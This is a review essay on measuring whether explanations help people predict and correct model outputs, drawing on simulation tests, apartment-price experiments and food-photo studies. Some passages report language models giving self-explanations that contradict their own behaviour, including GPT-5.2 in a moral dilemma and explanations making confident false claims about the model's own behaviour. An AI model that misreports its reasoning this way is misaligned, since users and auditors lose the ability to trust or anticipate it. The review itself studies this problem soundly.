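An explanation can greatly improve people's predictions of a model's output without teaching them anything about the model. Suppose participants read ten film reviews and predict whether a classifier will call each one positive. They get six right without explanations and all ten right with LIME, a gain of 40 percentage points, because the LIME display includes the model's predicted probability and they copy it. Now suppose they instead study LIME explanations of ten other reviews, then predict the original ten without help. If they still get six right, the gain is zero, and they have learned nothing from LIME that they can use on a new review. Hase and Bansal list three earlier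 studies in which participants saw explanations of the same items they were asked about.

Participants can also do well by ignoring the model. Hase and Bansal's review classifier was 81% accurate, so a person who judged every review correctly would match 81% of its outputs without knowing anything about the classifier. They therefore chose inputs so that the classifier was right on half of them. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the prediction, so always repeating the original prediction would score only 50%. Hase and Bansal also required an answer to every question, since letting people skip questions would favour explanations that apply to only a few cases.

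### Five methods tested on students

Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two tasks, classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and predicting from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Besides LIME, they tested Anchor, which finds a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction. The decision-boundary method edits the input step by step until the prediction changes, and shows the steps. The prototype method is itself a classifier that compares the input with stored examples and shows the closest one. The composite method combines the other four.

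The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They went back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations, and predicted the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they also answered the same questions twice, the second time with explanations of the original inputs. The experiment produced 2,166 responses. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

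| Method | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The first two columns group the responses by data, and the last two group them by test. Average accuracy before explanations was 63% on reviews and 71% on census records. Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. The 95% confidence intervals extended about 8 to 13 points on either side of each figure, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

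We should be somewhat cautious about even the two clear gains. With twenty comparisons at the 5% level, we'd expect about one to look significant by chance if no method worked. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but they had no control group that answered the questions twice without seeing explanations. All five methods show a positive change in the counterfactual test, which could mean that explanations helped a little or that people do better at a second attempt.

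One of their examples shows how explanations can fail to help people predict a model's output. The classifier labeled "a bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, but switched to negative after several words were changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". Participants had to predict its output for the changed sentence. Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" leads to a positive prediction, which gives no information about a sentence without that word. LIME gave every word a tiny weight, so its explanation didn't suggest that these changes would matter. After seeing explanations, participants got this question right 7 times out of 13.

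Participants also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict success. On film reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the chance of a correct prediction. The composite explanations of census records had an average rating of 5.1, the second highest for that data, but improved accuracy by 0.3 points. A relationship may still exist, but a developer would have learned little from these students' ratings about which explanations helped.

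### Explanations that language models write

Large language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested such explanations with counterfactual questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. GPT-4, for example, answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork. When asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, it said no.

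For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions. Crowd workers then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied. Precision is the share of implied answers that match the model's actual answers:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf{1}\bigl[h(x')=m(x')\bigr]$$

Here C* is the set of questions for which the explanation implies an answer, h(x′) is that answer, and m(x′) is the model's answer. A second measure, generality, is higher when these questions are more varied. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, both long superseded. Random guessing would score about 50%. Precision did not clearly differ between reasoning written before the answer and justifications written afterwards.

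People's opinion of an explanation was again a poor guide to its usefulness. Plausibility ratings had a correlation of only 0.012 with precision, although different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.388. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not make the models easier to predict.

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the test to longer outputs. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so they broke each explanation into small units, such as "mention the key event", and measured precision as the share of expected units that appeared in the model's next output. In the human evaluation, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. One reason may be that medical advice changes with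 small details. For example, a model might suggest gentler exercise to a person with chest pain, then suggest stopping a caffeine supplement once the person mentions taking one.

The procedure also worked less well on medical text. GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations into units correctly, compared with 96% for news, and only 52 of its 90 new medical questions were usable. The explanations may therefore not be the only cause of the low medical score. The high news score is also weak evidence that the explanations helped, because most readers would expect a news summary to mention the key event anyway, and neither precision measure subtracts what people could have predicted without an explanation.

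### Language models in place of participants

More recent work has restored that comparison. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a new question, and predicts the model's answer to the new question, first without an explanation and then with one. Collecting thousands of these predictions from people is expensive, so researchers increasingly use a second language model as the predictor, or simulator.

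Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this on a large scale. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of patients, employees and other cases, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted the answer for a similar case that differed in at most two features. Since there is less room to improve when unaided predictions are already good, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

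$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 points and the normalised gain is 30%. Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% after normalising. A model's own explanations raised accuracy more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when those models were stronger.

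Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to have a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men, contrary to that principle.

These results are encouraging, but they may not transfer to other tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, using five simulators up to Claude Opus 4.8. Ordinary explanations did not improve the simulators' predictions. After the explaining model received extra training, its explanations helped weak simulators but hurt strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about the model's own behaviour that were often wrong.

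It is also unclear whether a simulator's gain from explanations represents a person's. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.49 and 0.50 on the yes-or-no questions). But both were judging what an explanation implied. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) instead asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Strong language-model judges gained around 15 points in accuracy, and weak ones around 30. These gains aren't strictly comparable with the volunteers', since the judges worked on a larger set of questions and on explanations from three models. But on the questions both answered,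 a judge made the same yes-or-no prediction as a person only about 60% of the time.

The volunteers' comments suggest why confidence rose so much more than accuracy. Some explanations included a criterion that the reader could apply to the next question. Others were persuasive but irrelevant to that question, and a few volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a convincing detail.

### Simulators that bypass the explanation

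*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) warned that people in a simulation test may use their own knowledge of the world instead of the explanation. Language models have a great deal of such knowledge. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) presented evidence that simulators often solve the original task themselves and that explanations change their answers very little.

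They started from ConSim, a 2025 procedure in which a language model, called the simulator, is shown 20 texts with a classifier's predictions and then predicts the classifier's output for 20 more. In some versions, the simulator is also given explanations. Poché and colleagues used six datasets, four simulators and three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, written rationales, and concepts, which use lists of words to describe parts of the classifier's internal computation. The classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5.

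One version of the prompt contained only the task description and the class names. Simulators with this prompt still scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which required matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7) without any information about the classifier. This was presumably possible because the same texts were hard for both models. For three of the four simulators, average scores stayed between about 0.64 and 0.68 whatever the prompt contained. Concepts generally added one to three points. Attributions improved scores significantly with one simulator, and rationales with none. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, scored lower on average with every kind of explanation.

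IMDB film reviews gave the clearest evidence of a shortcut, in which simulators judged the sentiment themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Simulators that saw only the class names gave the true sentiment more than 90% of the time, but agreement with the classifier was between 45% and 53% across all the prompts, about the level of chance. Telling simulators to reproduce another classifier's answers, even when they disagreed, generally lowered their scores.

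The content of the explanation sometimes made no difference either. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the class "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. The average score was 0.712 with both methods. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the simulators could not solve the task as easily on their own.

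As a remedy, ConSim replaces the class names with labels such as Class_0, so the simulator has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues defeated this with an explanation that deliberately does nothing but name the predicted class, so that the explanation for Class_0 might be just "surgeon". This explanation changed the average score by only 0.002 when the class names were visible, but when they were hidden it scored 0.022 higher than the best other concept method and 0.138 higher than no explanation. As with the copied LIME probability, the score rose because the explanation gave away an answer. Removing the class names from explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a synonym can reveal a class just as well.

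Poché and colleagues recommend including this empty explanation in any test with hidden names, to show whether a method does better than revealing the label alone. They also recommend using more of the classifier's mistakes, several capable simulators, and new or difficult tasks that a language model can't already solve. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not use step-by-step reasoning, so stronger ones may make better use of explanations.

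This finding does not overturn the gains that Mayne and colleagues reported, because the simulator has the same prior knowledge with and without the explanation. Relying on that knowledge would tend to hide a real gain rather than create a false one. But a high raw score is poor evidence that an explanation is good, and a gain near zero may be due to the simulator rather than the explanation. Neither result shows how much a person would have gained.

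### Why a predictable output may still be wrong

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines the utility of an explanation as whether it helps users achieve their goal. In a simulation test, the goal is to predict the model's output, and a gain that remains after the controls is good evidence that the reader understands the model better. That understanding is useful to an auditor who wants to know in advance how a model will behave. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". An accurate description of this policy lets an auditor predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will answer.

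A person checking a single output already has the model's answer and needs to know whether it is right, which a simulation score does not measure. In their counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal also gave participants the true labels of the original inputs, which a fraud analyst deciding whether to block a payment does not have.

Chen and colleagues' results show that models' explanations can predict their answers better on a task where those answers are more often wrong. On the yes-or-no questions, the models were right 76% of the time and the precision of their explanations was 80%. On a second task, predicting which of two replies people would prefer, the models were right only 67% of the time, but precision was 89%. The comparison is rough because people simulated the models on the first task and GPT-4 did so on the second.

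Suppose the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow always used that rule. Anyone who learns this from an explanation can predict its output perfectly. A dog breeder who sees a snowy photograph labelled "wolf" may recognise a husky, but she would have recognised it without the explanation. Someone who can't tell the animals apart has learned to distrust the label, which is useful, but still doesn't know which snowy photographs show wolves. Being better at predicting a model's output helps people detect its errors only if they can also tell where its rule goes wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether higher scores lead to better results in practical uses such as debugging. Finding out requires an experiment that measures both how well people predict the output and how well they detect errors, as one on models of apartment prices did.

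## Apartment prices: understanding a model and correcting its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues measured how well people could predict a model's output and how well they corrected its mistakes. The final version, published in 2021, reports four experiments with 3,800 lay participants recruited through the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk. The researchers pre-registered each experiment, recording their hypotheses before running it.

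"Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability" argues that interpretability can't be measured directly. Researchers can instead change how many features a model uses, or whether people see its workings, and measure what people do. One change may affect different behaviours in different ways, so the study measured three separately: predicting the model's output, following the model when that helps, and correcting it when it makes a large mistake.

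### One model shown in four ways

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and a school. The simpler version of the model used only two of them:

$$\text{price}=350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms}+1{,}000\times\text{square feet}-260{,}000$$

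The first experiment had 1,250 participants and a two-by-two design. Participants saw either the two-feature model or one that used all eight features, and the coefficients (the numbers that multiply the features) were either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model.

All four groups with a model saw the same predicted prices, with one exception among the unusual apartments. The researchers gave the eight-feature model the same intercept and the same coefficients for bathrooms and square footage as the two-feature model, then chose apartments for which the two models' predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Readable and complex models usually make different predictions, so people may follow one more closely just because it is more accurate. Here, only the presentation could explain a difference between these groups.

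Participants first practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each, which gave them some idea of how good the model was. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the selling price.

For the last two apartments, the researchers exploited the $350,000 that the model adds for every bathroom. Apartment 11 was a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. Apartment 12 was an invented one-bedroom with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model prices it at $1,516,000, compared with $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom. An invented apartment has no true price, but the researchers were confident that the model's price was too high, and it's hard to disagree. They put both apartments last because people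 trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake.

### Measuring simulation, following and correction

Let m be the model's prediction, u_m the participant's guess at that prediction, u_a the participant's own final estimate, and a the actual selling price. The third experiment also collected an estimate u₁ before participants saw the model. In the table's invented example, the model predicts $1.2 million for an apartment that sold for $900,000. A participant first estimates $800,000, guesses that the model will predict $1.0 million, and settles on $1.1 million after seeing its prediction.

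| Measure | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation error | $\lvert m-u_m\rvert$ | $200,000 |
| Deviation from the model | $\lvert m-u_a\rvert$ | $100,000 |
| Prediction error | $\lvert a-u_a\rvert$ | $200,000 |
| Weight of advice | $\lvert u_a-u_1\rvert\,/\,\lvert m-u_1\rvert$ | 0.75 |

Weight of advice comes from research on how people take advice. It is 0 if a participant ignores the model, 0.5 if they average its prediction with their own, and 1 if they adopt its prediction. The participant in the example moved three-quarters of the way to the model's price, and their error doubled from $100,000 to $200,000. Deviation depends only on a person's final estimate. Someone whose estimate was $1.1 million throughout would also have a deviation of $100,000, but a weight of advice of 0.

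When the model overpriced an apartment, the researchers counted a large deviation from its prediction as a successful correction. But a large deviation doesn't show that the participant understood the mistake, because someone who distrusted the model everywhere would also deviate a lot. We therefore also need to look at how far participants deviated on ordinary apartments.

### Easier to predict, but less often corrected

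As expected, participants who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at predicting its output. Those who saw all eight coefficients of the larger model were the worst, even compared with participants who saw no coefficients. The largest difference in simulation error between any two groups was $129,000, and the average apartment sold for $1.2 million. A sum with eight terms is hard to do mentally, and the model lowered its price estimate for extra rooms, which may have looked like an error.

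On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model with visible coefficients deviated from its predictions about as much as people who saw the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients deviated from theirs. They reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, but didn't follow it more closely. Participants with a model were more accurate than participants without one, but less accurate on average than the model alone, so following it more closely would have helped. Average prediction errors in the four groups differed by at most $16,000, or about 1% of the average price.

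On apartment 12, participants who saw coefficients corrected the model less. Those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients estimated $1.48 million on average, almost the model's rounded price of $1.5 million. The published statistics imply that seeing either model's coefficients reduced the average deviation from the model's price by roughly $37,000. This effect was statistically clear (p = 0.003) but not large, at about 2.5% of the model's price.

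The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and with prices and fees divided by ten, in case people were unfamiliar with New York prices. The main results were the same. On apartment 12, the reduction in deviation was roughly $7,000 on a predicted price of $150,000, proportionally larger than in the first experiment. The difference in stated confidence did not recur.

Apartment 11 gave a weaker result. Deviation did not differ significantly between the four groups in the first experiment, or between people with visible and hidden coefficients in the second (p = 0.069). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a second bathroom may not have been unusual enough. In a later, unplanned analysis, people who saw coefficients made larger prediction errors on this apartment in both experiments. This is hard to reconcile with the deviation result in the first experiment.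 If an estimate lies between the real price and the model's, moving it closer to one moves it equally far from the other. The two measures can disagree only because of estimates outside that range, so the unplanned result needs some caution. Participants without any model were more accurate on apartment 11 than those with one, probably because the model's high price pulled estimates upwards.

Greater trust in the model doesn't explain these results very well. If seeing the coefficients had made people agree with the model more, participants would also have followed it more closely on ordinary apartments. They didn't, and the group that saw eight coefficients followed it least closely. These participants were somewhat less able to correct a large mistake, and they didn't get the usual benefit of relying more on a model that was mostly better than they were.

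### Estimating first

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard about any model. They then went through the apartments again, saw the model's predictions and revised their estimates. The first estimates were collected this early because, in a pilot where people saw the model after each estimate, those shown the two-feature model's coefficients soon began to make first estimates closer to its predictions. They had apparently learned the prices per bathroom and per square foot.

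The average weight of advice was between 0.55 and 0.64 in every group. The planned comparison, between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model, again found no significant difference. But in the paper's appendix, an analysis of all four groups found that showing the coefficients increased the weight of advice (p = 0.001). This weakens the claim that seeing a model's workings doesn't make people follow it more.

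This time, participants who saw coefficients corrected the model's prices for apartments 11 and 12 about as much as everyone else. The researchers proposed two reasons. The first was information overload. People shown many numbers may not notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms, and pricing the apartment themselves first gives them a chance to notice. The second was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate while their guess at the model's prediction was still on the screen. Those who could simulate the model well had guessed a high price for apartment 12, while those with hidden coefficients had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would account for the odd layout. In the third experiment, everyone saw their own first estimate instead.

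### Flagging the odd apartments

In the fourth experiment, 800 new participants used only the two-feature model and no longer guessed its prediction. For the two odd apartments, half of the participants saw a red message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, with a request to take this into consideration. One was the earlier apartment 12. The other, also invented, had three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, and its price under the formula was $1.14 million.

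Without the message, participants who saw coefficients again corrected the model less on both apartments (p < 0.001 for each). With the message, participants generally corrected it more, and seeing the coefficients made no significant difference. Nobody guessed the model's prediction, so the effect of visible coefficients doesn't depend on anchoring to one's own guess.

The evidence that overload causes the effect is more indirect. The message both pointed out the unusual layout and asked people to adjust for it, so the two groups may have responded alike because they followed the same instruction. The third experiment also differed from the first two in several ways, including a shorter practice phase and a second look at every apartment. Overload should presumably get worse with more numbers, but in each of the first two experiments, the group that saw two coefficients, not eight, had the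 average estimate for apartment 12 closest to the model's price. Anchoring might explain that, because this group was also the best at guessing the model's price.

Another possibility is that visible arithmetic makes a price look justified. A person who can see that three bathrooms at $350,000 each come to $1,050,000 has a reason for the high price, even if it's a bad one. The experiments did not record where people looked or what they were thinking, so it is unclear whether people found the price justified or failed to notice the bathrooms. Overload is a reasonable explanation, and it fits the eight-coefficient group's poor performance on ordinary apartments, but there is stronger evidence for the harm to error correction than for its cause.

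Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate before they see the model, and hiding the model's workings until somebody asks for them. They did not test the last idea. Their warning also had an unrealistic advantage, because it appeared only on apartments that they already believed the model had overpriced. A real detector would flag some odd apartments that the model had priced sensibly, and it would miss mistakes on ordinary ones. For example, the two-feature model priced an ordinary two-bedroom, one-bathroom test apartment at $1.33 million, although it had sold for $999,000.

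### Other users, other explanations

The participants were lay people who received a flat payment of between $1.00 and $2.50, so they earned nothing extra for a good estimate. An estate agent might notice without help that three bathrooms are unusual in a one-bedroom apartment. The evidence on whether people correct a model's mistakes comes from one kind of model, a linear one, and three unusual apartments, two of them invented, all with too many bathrooms. The use of a linear model matters less for the groups who couldn't see its coefficients, because they had no reason to think the model was simple.

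The coefficients are also a global explanation, the same for every apartment. The researchers used them to design the odd apartments, because the coefficients showed that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. Someone looking for a model's weaknesses can use a global explanation this way, with plenty of time and no particular apartment to price. A participant pricing one apartment has to apply the general rule to that case. A local explanation would make that connection by showing how much the three bathrooms added to the predicted price. This might draw attention to the mistake, or it might just give participants more numbers to read. The experiments on checking alerts with SHAP test which is more likely.

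The closest thing to an independent replication is an experiment by Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. They showed 796 Mechanical Turk workers pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices, with a bar chart of important features for each model, and asked which model would be more accurate. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The New York model was always the right answer, because the test listings came from New York. The charts came from SHAP, from one of two kinds of linear model, or from random numbers, as a placebo.

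Workers chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP and 54.8% with random numbers. Most of SHAP's advantage came from a version of the data with extra, sparser features, where workers scored 69.5% with SHAP and 60.2% with random numbers. On the other version, they scored 52.6% and 49.5%. Workers given random numbers may have beaten chance on the sparser version because the display included an error figure for each model, and choosing the model with the lower error gave the right answer in six of the ten examples. The number of features in the chart had no detectable effect, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found that people could predict a visible model much better when it used fewer features. Dinu and colleagues therefore question whether ease of prediction is a good proxy for interpretability in general. But nobody in their experiment had to correct a price, so it doesn't test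 the finding about apartment 12.

Later work on house prices has used many more houses. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reuses data from 437 people who estimated the prices of 240 houses before and after seeing a model's prediction, sometimes with a SHAP explanation. With a wider range of houses, a result is less likely to depend on one strange layout.

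*Comparables XAI* (2026) tried a different kind of explanation, which shows people similar cases with their actual values and the model's predictions for them. Adding a linear regression to the display made it too complex for less technical participants. Some participants noticed that the model had erred in the same direction on several similar cases, and one of them raised an estimate above the model's prediction because its predictions for the other cases had all been too low. This is only one participant's remark, but coefficients alone can't support this kind of correction, because they don't show how far the model's past predictions were from the truth.

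## Food photographs: an artificial task and a real decision compared

In the apartment experiments, people predicted the model's output and then estimated the price themselves. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, studied these two tasks in separate experiments. They wanted to know whether developers can learn which explanations help people make decisions by testing how well people predict an AI's decisions. They also doubted that people trust and prefer the explanations that help them most, which fits Hase and Bansal's finding that students' ratings did not predict their success in simulation tests.

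### The two tasks

Both experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals. The question in both was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The researchers simulated an AI that answered this question correctly 75% of the time.

The AI came with two kinds of explanation. One kind, which Buçinca and colleagues call inductive, showed four other photographs of meals that the AI treated as similar. They call it inductive because the reader has to work out from the examples which ingredients contribute the fat. The other kind, which they call deductive, listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and the reader could apply general knowledge about those ingredients to the meal.

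The AI's mistakes were visible in its explanations. For a plate of apples and beets, the ingredient list included avocados and bacon. When the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, a participant could see that the example photographs did not match the meal.

In the proxy task, 183 participants saw each photograph with its true fat content and an explanation, then predicted what the AI would decide. Each participant saw 12 photographs with examples and 12 with ingredient lists. In the actual task, 102 participants decided for themselves whether the meal contained that much fat. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw the AI's recommendation without an explanation, and 65 saw it with an explanation, again with 12 photographs for each kind of explanation. All participants were paid Mechanical Turk workers. The counts exclude 28 people who failed simple checks,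 such as naming the colour of the sky.

### More trust, fewer errors caught

| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** | | |
| AI's decisions predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| The same, when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Mental demand (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| **Actual task** | | |
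| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

In the proxy task, people preferred the examples to the ingredient lists and trusted them more. They rated the lists as more demanding, and 61% said the lists took more thinking. (The published p-value for the demand ratings, .0006, is probably a misprint for .006, which is still significant.) In the actual task, people preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, and 68% found them more helpful. Yet when the AI was wrong, people made the right decision much more often with the examples.

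People followed the AI more often when they rated it as more trustworthy. With ingredient lists, they accepted 81% of its right recommendations and 52% of its wrong ones, compared with 78% and 37% with examples, so most of the extra agreement was with its mistakes. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, because only a quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

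This comparison is fairly solid for a small experiment. The same 65 people saw both kinds of explanation, the difference in error detection was significant (p = .01), and Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both experiments. But each person probably saw only three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, so a difference of 15 percentage points amounts to less than one extra error caught for every two people.

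The evidence that explanations helped at all is weaker. People decided correctly 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendation alone, and 74% with an explanation as well. The test of the improvement from 68% to 74% (p = .02) treated about 2,000 answers as independent, although they came from 84 people, only 19 of whom saw no explanation. Participants could have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation.

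Buçinca and colleagues don't report how often those 19 people rejected wrong recommendations, and we can't work it out from the group's overall accuracy of 68%. If they accepted 80% of the right recommendations, they must have rejected 32% of the wrong ones, but if they accepted only 70%, they must have rejected 62%. Both kinds of explanation improved error detection in the first case, while in the second the examples made almost no difference and the ingredient lists made it worse.

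### One counterexample to proxy tasks

These experiments show that results from a proxy task need not carry over to a real decision. One counterexample is enough to establish this, but not to estimate how often results do carry over. That would require many more entries in Doshi-Velez and Kim's matrix of tasks and methods than the two tasks and two kinds of explanation tested here.

The results of the two tasks also differ less than they first appear to. Trust and preference reversed, but neither task showed a significant difference in overall accuracy between the two kinds of explanation. A developer who went by people's preferences would have chosen the examples after the proxy task and the ingredient lists after the actual task, and the examples turned out to be better for catching errors. With only two options, the proxy task may have favored the better one by luck. Still, the results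 are stronger evidence against relying on people's preferences than against using proxy tasks.

The proxy task also had a weakness as a test of understanding. Participants saw the true fat content, and the AI was right 75% of the time, so anyone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have correctly predicted 75% of its decisions. Participants correctly predicted only 64%. Unlike Hase and Bansal's tests, the proxy task did not guard against this shortcut. It also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell from the 64% whether anybody learned anything from them. A better simulation test might have predicted the difference in error detection.

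The actual task was artificial in other ways. An accuracy of 46% on a yes-or-no question is no better than guessing, so participants had little relevant knowledge of their own. They could still catch errors by noticing that churros didn't match the food in the examples. A real model's explanation can look sensible even when the prediction is wrong, as when a heat map highlights the right object but the label is wrong. Unlike these participants, a dietitian might learn more from a list of ingredients than from photographs.

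Buçinca and colleagues class the actual task as application-grounded because the system's intended users were not necessarily experts. However, participants did not have to eat the meals. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) points out that people might act more cautiously, or not act at all, when a decision is real than when it is hypothetical, as in a questionnaire.

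### Whether people read the explanations

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to attention. Predicting the AI's decision requires thinking about the AI, while someone judging a meal can just accept its recommendation. People tend to avoid mental effort, even in high-stakes work such as medical diagnosis. On this account, people in the proxy task had to study both kinds of explanation and preferred the easier one, while those in the actual task found the ingredient lists too much work to check and accepted the recommendation. They may also have thought the AI more competent because its lists took more thought.

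This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. The researchers asked about mental demand only in the proxy task and did not measure attention in either task. Other differences between the tasks could also have affected trust. For example, only participants in the proxy task knew the true fat content, and only the explanations in the actual task included the AI's answer.

A third study gave the attention account some indirect support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the actual task in person while thinking aloud. The researchers expected results like those of the online version, but eight of the eleven preferred the examples, nine said they trusted them more and ten found them easier to understand, much as in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made people think harder about them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues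 (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, also list as a limitation of thinking aloud that it changes how people approach a task.

If only 37% of people preferred examples, as in the online experiment, eight or more out of eleven would do so about 2% of the time. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but graduate students may have different preferences from crowd workers, and no comparison group did the task in silence. The participants also agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw examples, the opposite of the online result. Some didn't notice that the meal differed from the four examples, and others thought it was similar enough.

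Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, offer more direct evidence that people often skip explanations. For each of 15 university students, their 283 online participants predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final prediction. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation of which facts mattered most, presented as highlighting, a bar chart or text. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on this step, although that figure may include the 72 people who saw no explanation.

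Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87% of those tested missed it. They concede that they hid it too well, and the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in that case. Across all cases, people took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them. If that pattern holds in real work, people will pay least attention to an explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

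Spending more time with an explanation did not necessarily make people better at judging when the AI was right. Those who saw text took about four times as long to make their final choice as those who saw no explanation. When the AI disagreed with them, people with no experience of AI who read text switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers had changed the AI before they tested text and bar charts, so the comparison between formats is rough.

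Experts in realistic settings may not turn to explanations when they most need them either. Nagendran and colleagues tracked the gaze of 19 intensive-care physicians choosing drug doses in a simulated ward. The physicians looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice. Fixations on the explanations rose from 75 to 94. This increase was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real one. How useful the physicians found an explanation did not correlate with how much they looked at it. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports that the full group of 38 physicians chose to stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The unsafe doses were extreme, so the physicians may not have needed an explanation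 to recognise them.

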